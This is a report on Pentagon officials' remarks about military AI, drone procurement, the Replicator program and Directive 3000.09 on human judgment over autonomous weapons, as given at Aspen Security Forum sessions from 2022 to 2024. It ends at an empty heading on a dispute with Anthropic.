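# Pentagon officials on military AI and autonomy at the Aspen Security Forum

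## The forum, its Pentagon speakers and the record they left

The Aspen Security Forum is a conference on national security and foreign policy held each July in Aspen, Colorado. Cabinet secretaries, generals, foreign ministers and company executives answer questions there in public, mostly from journalists. The series began in 2010, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Past Forums* page, and since at least 2021 it has also had a shorter Washington edition late in the year. Officials from Republican and Democratic administrations had attended for years when the Defense Department withdrew its speakers the day before the 2025 forum opened, according to Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025).

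The Aspen Strategy Group, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, organizes the forum. The group grew out of yearly arms control meetings that the strategist Paul Doty began in 1971, and William Perry, Brent Scowcroft and Joseph Nye formally founded it in 1984. Its discussions are private and off the record, and the Aspen Institute's *About the Aspen Strategy Group* attributes much of the group's success to this rule. The forum is the same network's public event. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former ambassador Nicholas Burns chair the group, and its executive director, Anja Manuel, also runs the forum.

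Some of the companies that pay for the forum sell to the Pentagon. Supporters of the Aspen Security Forum (2026) include Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Suppliers also sit on the panels. Christian Brose of Anduril shared a stage with two Pentagon technology officials in 2023, and a year later the head of Amazon Web Services' Defense Department business sat beside the secretary of the Army. Officials on such panels are talking to vendors as well as the public, which may be one reason so much of the discussion is about how to do business with the department.

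### How a session works

Each session is either a "fireside chat", with one guest and one interviewer, or a panel. On the agendas of the Aspen Security Forum (2023) and the Aspen Security Forum (2024), most sessions with Pentagon officials are scheduled for 30 to 40 minutes, though they range from 25 minutes to an hour. Panelists have to share this time. In July 2024, for example, Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, had a 40-minute slot with three company executives and a moderator, so an even split would have given him less than ten minutes.

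The interviewers come from outlets such as NBC News, the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal, and the audience gets to ask few questions. Occasionally a host does the interview, as when a CBS journalist dropped out of the Washington edition in December 2022 and Manuel interviewed Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Dr. Kathleen H. Hicks Participates in a Fireside* (2022) is a full transcript of that conversation and gives a fair idea of the format's strengths and limits.

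Manuel asked every question. One was based on a newspaper report, a few days old, of a $19 billion backlog of weapons for Taiwan. Manuel asked whether there was a backlog and, if so, what the Pentagon was doing to clear it. Hicks replied "emphatically" that aid to Ukraine was not slowing sales to Taiwan, since Ukraine was getting used equipment from American stocks while Taiwan was buying new equipment. Hicks did not say whether the backlog existed, and Manuel moved on. Manuel pressed harder on whether the United States could train Taiwan's forces as it had trained Ukraine's, and Hicks gave a hedged reply that much of such training need not happen on the island.

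Hicks made no announcements, and the new initiatives that came up were already public: military arrangements with Australia, which the two governments had announced the day before, and an Office of Strategic Capital to connect investors with defense needs. This seems typical, because the questions are about current news and officials save their announcements for events they control. The July 2024 forum opened three days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and closed two days before Joe Biden left the presidential race. The Aspen Institute's *Making and Breaking Down Headlines at Aspen Security Forum* described that year's conversations as evolving "alongside the news of the day".

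The forum is useful for hearing which problems officials raise unprompted, how they explain delays, and whether their explanations change when they return a year later. It is a poor place to look for new policy. What officials leave out is much weaker evidence than what they say, because a general's failure to mention autonomous weapons means very little if nobody asked about them.

### Who speaks for the Pentagon

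Authority over military technology is spread across the department, and the weight of a remark depends on what the speaker controls. The defense secretary and the deputy secretary are at the top. The deputy runs the department day to day and settles disputes over its budget. Hicks told Manuel that a good part of the job was getting people to "sign that paperwork and move it from pile A to pile B".

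Beneath them, the secretary's civilian under secretaries and assistant secretaries write policy and oversee programs. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering in 2023 and 2024, oversaw science, prototypes and experiments. Another under secretary oversees acquisition, meaning the purchase and upkeep of equipment. DIU can pay a company to build and test a prototype, but one of the armed services usually has to fund a large order.

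The services do most of the buying. The secretaries and uniformed chiefs of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force recruit, train and equip troops. Combatant commanders use these forces, each in a region or a field such as space. The admiral in charge of Indo-Pacific Command can explain why the Pacific needs thousands of drones and lobby for them, but a service has to put them in its budget. Special Operations Command is an exception because Congress has given it its own buying powers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the president's senior military adviser and commands no forces.

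The table lists the senior Pentagon officials on the main programs of the two July forums and of the Washington edition between them. The Aspen Security Forum's *ASF* (2023) page has the agenda for the Washington edition.

| Role | July 2023 | December 2023, Washington | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's civilian staff | Heidi Shyu (research and engineering), John Plumb (space policy) | Mara Karlin (strategy, plans and capabilities) | none |
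| DIU | Doug Beck | Doug Beck | Doug Beck |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | none | none | none |
| Service secretaries and chiefs | Christine Wormuth (Army) | none | Christine Wormuth (Army) |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | none | none | Gen. CQ Brown |
| Combatant commanders | Adm. John Aquilino (Indo-Pacific), Gen. James Dickinson (Space) | Gen. Bryan Fenton (Special Operations), Gen. Anthony Cotton (Strategic) | Gen. Christopher Cavoli (Europe), Gen. Stephen Whiting (Space), Gen. Laura Richardson (Southern) |
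| Intelligence agencies | Rob Joyce (National Security Agency), Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth (National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency) | none | Lt. Gen. Jeff Kruse (Defense Intelligence Agency) |

Combatant commanders account for seven of the 19 appearances, more than any other group. Among the services, only the Army sent its secretary, and none sent its chief. The absence of Navy and Air Force leaders is a real gap, because those services buy the uncrewed ships and aircraft. At the Aspen Security Forum (2022), both the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, and its chief of staff, General Brown, had sessions. Beck is the only person in all three columns, so the Aspen record on buying commercial technology relies heavily on his account.

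Four sessions at the two July forums had AI in their titles. Technology executives appeared in all four, but a Pentagon official appeared in only one, when Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, joined Microsoft's president in 2023. Pentagon officials therefore made most of their comments about military AI at Aspen in sessions on other subjects.

### The missing AI office, and Hicks

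The most noticeable gap in the table is the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which is responsible for getting the whole department to adopt data and AI. The Pentagon created the post of chief digital and AI officer in 2021. The new organization took over the chief data officer's job and absorbed Advana, a data platform, along with the Defense Digital Service and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order* (Demarest, 2023). Its task was to oversee AI and also to speed it up.

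No CDAO chief is on the agenda of any July forum from 2022 to 2025, on the 2026 session list, or on the Washington agendas of 2021 and 2023. Craig Martell, who held the post in 2023, did speak publicly that year, joining Hicks at the Pentagon on November 2 to present the department's new data and AI strategy to reporters. Beck, Fenton, Cotton and Karlin spoke at the Washington forum five weeks later.

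Hicks appeared at forum events at least twice. In April 2021 she spoke at the forum's online conference on the Biden administration's first hundred days. Aspen Institute España's *The Biden Administration's First 100 Days in Review* (2021) lists military modernization among its subjects. The interview with Manuel followed in December 2022 and covered China, Taiwan, Ukraine, hypersonic missiles and space. Hicks also praised the Marines for new ways of using existing trucks and missiles. Manuel asked about innovation and mentioned DIU by name, but AI and autonomous weapons did not come up.

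Hicks was not on the July program in 2023 or 2024. In August 2023, the month after Beck and Shyu spoke at Aspen, she used another venue to announce Replicator, the plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* reports another speech on AI policy, also given elsewhere, in October 2024. These speeches are the best starting point for the department's considered position on AI in those years. Aspen adds the views of officials who had to buy the equipment or fight with it, given in answer to questions they had not written.

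### Remote control, autonomy and AI

People discussing drones often confuse three ideas that a single example can distinguish. A small quadcopter carrying an explosive charge is under remote control if a pilot watches its camera feed, finds an enemy truck, decides to hit it and steers the drone into it. Jamming the radio link will usually end the attack.

Autonomy means the machine carries out some of those steps without the pilot, and it may be autonomous in one step but not another. A quadcopter that follows a preset route by satellite navigation flies autonomously but does not control the use of force. If the pilot marks the truck on the screen, the jammer cuts the link, and the drone flies the last few hundred meters on its own, the drone has steered itself, but a person chose the target. If the operator instead sends the drone toward a stretch of road, where it finds a truck and dives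 on it with no further human action, it is an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines such a system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

AI is separate from autonomy. In this setting it usually means software that has learned a task from data, such as recognizing vehicles after training on thousands of pictures. That software could draw a box around the truck on the pilot's screen and leave the rest to the pilot. The drone would then use AI but have no autonomy over force. A drone that homes in on any radar whose signal matches a stored list needs no machine learning, yet it can still be an autonomous weapon. So an official who promises more AI or more drones has not said whether a person or the weapon will pick the targets.

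### How far to trust the transcripts

For most sessions, the forum's website has a page with a video and a transcript to read or download. Many of the transcripts are automated and garble names and numbers. They also keep the muddled sentences of live speech. In the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *Resilience in the Face of Transformation* (2024), the panel with Wormuth, the moderator's first remark about resilience runs two sentences together: "Anja just introduced this topic of resilience is a bit of an inkblot topic".

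Someone plainly edited the Pentagon's transcript of the Hicks interview. Where Hicks credits the Taiwan story to The New York Times, the editor inserted "[sic]" because Manuel had attributed it to The Wall Street Journal. Yet the transcript also has Hicks praising cooperation with Australia's "FA-8 teams", which must be a slip for the F/A-18, the fighter on which the Growler, mentioned in the same sentence, is based. Since an edited government transcript can contain such an error, an unedited one deserves even more caution.

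The forum's transcripts are reliable enough to establish the subject of an exchange, the order of the argument and the general meaning of an answer. Dollar figures, drone quantities, program names and any sentence whose meaning depends on one small word need to be checked against the recording. For example, "can" and "can't" sound much alike on a stage microphone, and confusing them would reverse the meaning of a statement about human control of weapons.

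The collection is also incomplete. The list of videos and transcripts on the 2023 page omits Aquilino and Dickinson, who were both on that year's agenda, and the list for December 2023 omits Cotton. The page for the 2021 Washington edition, *ASF* (Aspen Security Forum, 2021), lacks the sessions of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the Navy secretary and the Marine commandant. A session missing from a list may still have a transcript. Kendall's interview is absent from the list on the 2022 page, but a separate library (Aspen Security Forum, 2022) has the transcript.

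## Buying and fielding autonomous systems: the 2023 and 2024 panels

The Pentagon tests many promising drones and software products but buys few of them in large numbers. People in the defense business call the gap between a working prototype and a large order the "valley of death", and it was the subject of Aspen panels in July 2023 and July 2024. Gordon Lubold of The Wall Street Journal moderated both panels, and Doug Beck of DIU appeared on both. Between the two, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, which set a quantity and a date for moving from prototypes to large orders. Readers can therefore check some of what the officials said against what the Pentagon later bought.

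### The wait after a successful test

According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge* (2023), the transcript of the July 19 panel, Heidi Shyu's office was running a series of trials called the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER). The office started from a scenario for a future war, asked the Joint Staff and combatant commanders what they would need to fight it, and then looked for companies that already had a prototype. About 500 people came to an industry day, and the companies it picked spent a week testing equipment with the National Guard. Some of the feedback was basic, such as asking a firm to toughen its device to survive a fall. The equipment was due to go next to a large military exercise, after which Shyu would show the services and commanders a list of what had worked.

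One marine refused to give a prototype back and took it on deployment, which Shyu counted as a sign of demand. But a marine cannot order equipment, so the service has to request the money. Shyu explained that a service usually wants to see a demonstration before it does so, and its request then goes through a two-year budget cycle. During that time, the company makes no sale, even though its product works and has a willing customer.

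Shyu had a small fund to cover this wait. The year before, it had split $100 million equally among ten companies. One of them used its share to fit a mine-detecting sensor to an uncrewed underwater vehicle, and Shyu said the fund had brought delivery forward by two years. In 2023 the fund had $150 million for 11 companies, an average of just under $14 million each. That can pay for a small first production run, and Shyu did not claim it could do much more.

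*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history of Replicator by the former deputy secretary and her speechwriter, reports that nine of the first 23 projects RDER tested in the field were mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. That is a respectable rate for prototypes, but it doesn't show how many units anyone bought.

Beck, then about two months into the job, described DIU's history as three phases. The first was to get the Pentagon and technology companies talking at all, and the second was to prove that commercial technology could solve a real military problem. The third, which Beck summed up as "focus, speed and scale", was to use such technology in large numbers on the military's most important problems. Beck added that without large orders, the work does not make economic sense for the companies.

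Lubold asked whether the small task forces that Central Command had set up to try out drones were a model for other commanders. Beck replied with an example of progress from the Navy. It had reached about 100 uncrewed vessels doing real work, Beck said, and in April it had announced a larger effort with its Fourth Fleet, using sensors and AI to monitor activity at sea. Beck did not suggest that any of the vessels chose targets.

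### Brose's objection

Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought most of this missed the point. Brose argued that the services control the money needed to solve combatant commanders' problems. A commander can try three drones and like them, but unless someone then says that they work and orders a thousand, "it's all theater". Brose thought much recent innovation had been "the appearance of reality without delivering real capability".

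Brose blamed the planning method more than the officials who run purchases. The Pentagon writes detailed requirements years ahead, which he argued makes sense for an aircraft carrier that only one company can build but works badly for products that change quickly. If he had been asked 15 years earlier to specify a mobile device, he said, he would have described an excellent flip phone. He wanted the government to buy cheap systems in large lots and replace them every few years, so that new companies could see a market worth entering. That policy would benefit his employer, Anduril, whose business fits this description, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

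Neither official disputed the charge of theater. Shyu responded by describing the two funds, and Brose then said Congress was considering a bigger one, of up to $1 billion, for DIU to move products from prototype to first use. When an Air Force Academy instructor asked what the panelists would change, Brose said that people were "wildly overthinking this problem" and that the government should just buy what it says it needs. Beck said "amen" and asked for easier movement of talent in and out of government. Only Shyu spoke in favor of the existing system, saying that not every prototype should reach production, because each service has a finite budget and has to rank its needs.

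I find Shyu's point stronger than its reception suggests, since some of what looks like theater is a filter doing its job.

 The hard cases are products that a service has tested, ranked highly and still cannot pay for until the next budget.

Replicator was already in preparation when the panel met, though Beck gave no hint of it at Aspen. According to Hicks and Sherman, by mid-July 2023 a small team around Hicks, including Beck, had a plan with the working title "The Thing" to mass-produce cheap autonomous systems.

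### July 2024: more money, the same contracts

Beck returned on July 17, 2024, with three company executives. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Start Ups to the Rescue* (2024), Beck says DIU was further along than he had dreamed possible but still had a long way to go. Congress had given DIU about $1 billion, or $983 million according to Hicks and Sherman. How DIU could spend the money mattered as much as the amount. Congress normally appropriates separately for research, purchases and upkeep, and an office cannot use one kind of money for another purpose. Part of DIU's new budget was "colorless", meaning DIU could spend it on any of these.

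DIU had also begun to require a "pathway to scale", a plausible route to a large purchase, before it would start a prototype. Previously it had looked for interest from someone in the department. It had placed staff with the commands for the Pacific and Europe, and it convened the department's other innovation offices. Beck said 267 offices described themselves that way. Tara Murphy Dougherty, chief executive of the defense software company Govini, had complained minutes earlier that more than 40 technology incubators were too many.

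Murphy Dougherty complained mainly about what happens after a company gains initial access to the Pentagon. The Army had just told companies it planned a ten-year software contract worth about $1 billion that would be entirely cost-plus, meaning the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee. Venture-backed firms have usually already spent their investors' money building a finished product, and they want to sell it at a fixed price. "None of our companies can bid on that," Murphy Dougherty said. Troy Demmer of Gecko Robotics described a similar problem. A Navy fleet was using the company's inspection robots and a three-star admiral wanted more, but the available contracts did not fit a fixed-price product.

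Lubold asked who the villain was. Beck answered that it was sometimes policy and sometimes law, "but much more frequently it's culture", meaning habit, ego and the protection of turf. Contracting officers worry about the immediate risk of doing something unusual, while the risk of being unprepared for a war seems abstract. Beck wanted to train many more contracting officers and build a record of successes. The best success so far was a system for stopping hostile drones. DIU had prototyped it with Special Operations Command in 2020, and the command then bought it in quantity from Anduril.

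The two explanations are more alike than they seem. Murphy Dougherty thought that the Army's contracting staff did not understand how companies like Govini make money, which training could fix. But a friendlier culture does not help a firm that cannot bid unless somebody also rewrites the contract. Such rewriting seems to have been rare, since by Murphy Dougherty's figures defense technology start-ups won about 1% of government contracts each year, with no sign of growth.

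*Defense Innovation Delivering Critical Capabilities to Warfighters at Speed and Scale* (Vergun, 2024), the Pentagon's own news report on the session, confirms the remarks about culture and flexible money. It omits the number of innovation offices and dates DIU to 2015, whereas Beck says 2017 in the forum's transcript.

### One Army drone, three budgets

Near the end, Beck explained how the new money was supposed to work, using the example of a small drone for Army companies, which are units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. The Army wanted the drone because of what it had seen in Ukraine. US fiscal years start in October, so fiscal 2024 was then in its last quarter.

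In fiscal 2024 DIU would pay for prototypes and help the Army choose among them, as it always had. Because Congress had changed the law, DIU could also pay for the first drones to reach soldiers, spending tens of millions of dollars instead of the single-digit millions it had once spent. In fiscal 2025 the Army would find money in its existing budget lines, while DIU's share shrank. By fiscal 2026 the regular budget process would have had time to catch up, and the Army could pay for large quantities itself.

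This plan funds the two-year wait that Shyu had described, first with DIU's money and then with the Army's, but does not shorten it. Shyu's funds did the same on a smaller scale, but they gave a company only one payment, and the service still had to take over afterwards. Beck's version specifies who pays each year and requires the service to contribute before its own budget request comes through. That is an improvement, because a service that has already spent its own money is less likely to drop the project.

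The plan's weak point was its dependence on Congress passing budgets. In fiscal 2025 Congress passed no regular defense budget, and the military spent a whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's level, which impedes the kind of shift Beck had planned for that year. In fiscal 2026, when regular funding was meant to take over, the administration confined most growth in defense spending to one-time investments outside the regular budget.

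T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator at DIU, recalled in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that one Army brigade, which previously had no modern drones, had received Ghost-X and C-100 reconnaissance drones by about May 2025. The drones appear to have come from the effort Beck described. They show that the first step worked but provide little evidence about the third. Beck gave no update at Aspen in 2025 because the Pentagon withdrew its speakers that July.

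### What Replicator promised

Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in multiple domains such as air and sea. The Pentagon wanted large numbers of cheap systems in the Pacific that could make a Chinese attack harder. The name reflects a second aim, which was for senior leaders to push one kind of equipment through the Pentagon quickly and then repeat the method with others.

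Under Replicator, the services proposed systems and bought them, and DIU coordinated the work. Replicator was not a new office or a separate purchasing program. Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Christopher Grady, met the responsible officials every quarter to settle disputes. Hicks and Sherman say that most of the speed came from doing steps at the same time. Normally a command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that the military needs a system, passing a memo along for weeks, but for Replicator they did this together on a secure call.

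The selections came in two tranches:

| | First tranche | Second tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks approved it | December 2023 | Summer 2024 |
| Pentagon announced it | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| Main additions | Systems close to production, including the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives on a target | Small company-level drones, low-cost long-range strike, and software to help different systems communicate and work together |
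| Money | Largely funds moved from slower programs | Whoever nominated a system had to find the money, except for the software |

The effort was to cost about $1 billion over two years, split roughly evenly between them. Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget six months late and did not pass a regular budget for the following year. In April 2025, four months before the August deadline, Senator Roger Wicker said $500 million had been spent so far. A law enacted that July provided another $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, too late to help much in meeting the deadline.

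### Hundreds delivered, thousands on order

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Hicks said that Replicator was on track. On August 21, 2025, days before the deadline, Allen gave the clearest public figure so far, saying that the military had received "hundreds" of drones and had thousands more on contract when he left about two months earlier. He called this "sort of mission accomplished", which is generous given that the goal was to have thousands in the hands of troops.

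Replicator very probably missed its end-of-August deadline. Deliveries would have had to grow from hundreds to several thousand in about two months, and The Wall Street Journal reported that September that delays were one reason the Pentagon had moved the work elsewhere. Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say whether manufacturers delivered enough in time. Parts of the program are secret, so a late surge can't be ruled out.

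At the Brookings Institution event, Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's deputy director, gave two reasons that seem convincing. The first was that Replicator spent some of its money on new companies that might not reach volume production in time, in order to have more suppliers in the long run. The second was that the team started with the wrong problem. When Hicks promised thousands of systems, Kumar thought first about hardware, but a commander cannot do much with thousands of drones without software to direct them. Allen's team spent about six months just gathering the necessary data from around the department.

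Supply chains are a less persuasive explanation. Kumar thought Replicator's quantities were too small to test them properly, though high winds and wildfires interrupted work at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade. The late budgets surely hurt too. Nobody has published enough to rank these causes, and most accounts come from people who ran the program.

By Brose's standard, the result is mixed. Replicator led to orders for thousands of systems, so it was more than theater. Brose, whose company, Anduril, makes the Ghost-X, had defended the program in December 2023 and told anonymous industry critics to help or be quiet. The brigade commander in Allen's account found the new drones among the unit's most lethal systems, but his staff then spent an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

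### DAWG and the $55 billion request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command, took over the first phase of Replicator. A separate task force took on the second phase, which covered defending bases against drones. Asked about Replicator in December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, replied "It's alive," quoting *Young Frankenstein*.

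The administration then asked for a much larger budget for DAWG. At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that it would go from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The 2027 figure is about 240 times the 2026 figure and 55 times the planned cost of Replicator's first phase.

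Ernst also asked whether the path from prototype to production worked. Emil Michael, who holds Shyu's old job, gave the example of Castelion, a company developing a cheap hypersonic missile. The Pentagon had said it would sign a two-year contract for at least 500 missiles a year once the missile passed its tests. This is close to Brose's 2023 request for a promised market that would let a company invest in a factory. The larger plan, for more than 12,000 missiles over five years, still depended on Congress for authority and money.

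Congress has been unenthusiastic about how the administration wanted to pay for its plans. Much of the proposed increase in defense spending relied on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations. Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June. By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

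The Senate appropriators' bill has an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the regular budget, spread across the services. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists a total of $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, about a ninth of what the administration wanted for DAWG alone. The committee argues that "one-time infusions of cash" cannot sustain progress in areas such as drones, which need steady increases every year. The same reasoning was behind Beck's third year, when the regular budget was supposed to take over.

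None of this is law. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Congress had still not settled the 2027 defense budget on November 23, more than seven weeks into the fiscal year. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. DAWG may therefore get a large increase on its $225 million, but the $55 billion looks out of reach this year.

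## Human judgment over the use of force: what was said and what was not

The procurement panels of 2023 and 2024 were about buying uncrewed systems faster, and nobody on them discussed who would decide when those systems open fire. In 2024 even the word "responsibly" came from a company head, not from Doug Beck of DIU. The Pentagon's policy on that question dated from 2012, and the department had rewritten it six months before the 2023 forum. Heidi Shyu, one of the officials on stage that year, had a formal role in applying it.

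### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a requirement that a human approve each shot "doesn't even exist". People often read the directive that way, and Horowitz complains that even Pentagon officials cite such a requirement. Horowitz's office wrote the 2023 version, so Horowitz's reading carries some weight.

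The first step is to classify the weapon. A drone that steers itself into a truck its operator has marked counts as semi-autonomous. One that chooses a truck to attack along a stretch of road is autonomous, even if the operator can watch and call off the attack.

Both drones have to meet the human judgment rule, but with the second one the judgment comes earlier. Before launch, somebody has to decide that enemy trucks are using that road, that civilian traffic is unlikely, and that the software can tell the two apart. The drone must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. If the commander gets all this right, the strike can comply with the policy even if nobody saw the truck before the drone hit it.

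The duty falls on the people who use these weapons as well as on their designers. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, for the Pentagon's own news service, that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea plausibly needs less supervision than a drone over a town, so a fixed level would make little sense. But without one, outsiders can't easily say when a commander has exercised too little judgment. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

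### Who reviews a new weapon

The drone that hunts along the road would normally need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A working group from several Pentagon offices helps prepare cases, but Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the senior reviewers still make the decision.

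Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for a person to handle one by one. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The same few officials could therefore be responsible for both speed and review. Kathleen Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady settled disputes to keep Replicator moving, while Hicks also held the waiver power and Grady, as vice chairman, was a reviewer. This is not evidence that either of them did less than the review required, but the safeguard depended heavily on officials who had promised speed.

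It is hard to tell how often the review has stopped or changed anything. As of 2019, no weapon had gone through it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposal had been both autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or any such proposal had received a waiver. It found later Pentagon statements more ambiguous.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare says many people believe it does, even inside the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to the lack of a ban. It accepts that the Pentagon is serious about having procedures, but considers them an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of weapons that choose their own targets. Lawfare and Human Rights Watch agree on what the policy does but differ on whether a careful review can make such a weapon acceptable.

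### The principles for AI

Where a weapon uses AI, a second policy applies. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, adopted five principles for all the department's AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to autonomous weapons:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise judgment and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use |
| Equitable | People take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias |
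| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and design |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for them |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off |

These principles are so general because they apply to supply software as much as to drones. The last one is the most relevant to a weapon in flight. It calls for an off switch, which is a weaker requirement than approval beforehand, particularly if a jammer has cut the radio link.

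### Wormuth and Brown at Aspen

Christine Wormuth came to Aspen twice as secretary of the Army. The Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Christine Wormuth* (2023) is mostly about a soldier who had run into North Korea that week, poor recruiting, and a senator who was blocking military promotions. When Courtney Kube of NBC News asked about the Army's part in a possible war with China, Wormuth talked about supply lines, air defense and long-range missiles, including one that could sink ships from land. Drones, AI and human control of weapons did not come up.

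Wormuth said more about technology a year later. The Army was investing billions of dollars in uncrewed aircraft, defenses against them and electronic warfare, she said on the 2024 panel, according to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript. Her example of better software was predictive logistics, which means working out in advance what supplies troops will need and where. The Army was already using it to support Ukraine. She also wanted robots to take over some supply work to free soldiers for other tasks.

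A mistake in these jobs sends the wrong parts to the wrong place, so it isn't surprising that the use of force did not come up. It was more relevant to the drones, but Wormuth mentioned them only as an investment, and Gordon Lubold did not ask what they would be allowed to do. He did ask about the cost-plus contracts that a software executive had attacked the day before. Wormuth defended them for projects with high technical risk or unclear requirements, but agreed that the choice was the Army's.

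General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke on July 19, 2024. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with General CQ Brown, Jr* (2024), drones come up mainly as a threat and as inexpensive weapons. Jennifer Griffin of Fox News asked about warships in the Red Sea firing million-dollar missiles at thousand-dollar drones. Brown replied that the military needed cheaper defenses alongside its best ones, and mentioned directed energy, such as lasers.

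Asked later whether Taiwan was buying the right weapons, Brown said that war was still a contest of political wills but that drones and cyberattacks had changed how countries fight it. He said a mix of weapons, not only expensive ones, could make Taiwan a harder target. Brown did not discuss AI or human control, and Griffin did not ask about either.

### Esper and Jenkins on whether limits can work

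A panel on July 21, 2023, discussed limits on AI weapons, but none of the panelists spoke for the Pentagon. Esper had left office in 2020 and was a partner at Red Cell, a venture capital firm that invests in defense. Bonnie Jenkins was the State Department's under secretary for arms control. The third panelist was Anja Manuel, the forum's director, and David Sanger of The New York Times moderated.

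According to the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), Esper judged any treaty by whether it served American interests and whether the United States could verify that others complied. Limits on AI are hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but whether a drone waits for its operator's approval may depend only on software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Jenkins said that governments were working on ways to verify limits on new technologies but were "not there yet".

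Jenkins concluded that countries should begin with norms, meaning shared expectations that no treaty enforces. The State Department had published a declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy that February. Jenkins cited as a precedent an American pledge not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which had led to a UN resolution supported by 155 countries. The precedent is imperfect because such a test scatters debris that other countries can track, while a breach of a norm on AI weapons might leave no trace.

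Esper was more worried about losing the race for military AI. He argued that whoever mastered it first would dominate warfare for some time, and that the United States was moving too slowly. He thought treaties could not keep up with the technology but still wanted guardrails like those he had issued in 2020 (the automated transcript has "barbells" for "guardrails"). Manuel thought he was too pessimistic about treaties. She said the United States had proposed UN control of nuclear technology in 1946, and the first real nuclear arms control treaty came in 1963. Her example supports starting early, though a 17-year wait is very long for a technology changing as fast as AI.

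Sanger then brought up the difference between a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. From conversations with people at the Pentagon, he understood that they meant the second, not necessarily the first. Esper wanted different rules for different weapons. He was content with a person on the loop for the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, but wanted a person in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

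This is close to the directive's approach, which also treats ship defense as a special case. Manuel, by contrast, had said earlier that the United States was "holding the line on keeping the human in the loop". The directive did not require this, though it may have been a fair description of practice. No serving Pentagon official was there to correct her or confirm what Sanger had heard.

All three panelists wanted to keep AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Jenkins said that Britain and France had already joined the United States in a commitment to human involvement. Esper also saw a use for AI in the warning systems that inform such a decision, since it could search large amounts of data for signs of an attack. Sanger replied that if an adversary uses AI to move faster, a human in the loop has less time to think.

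### The dispute with Anthropic

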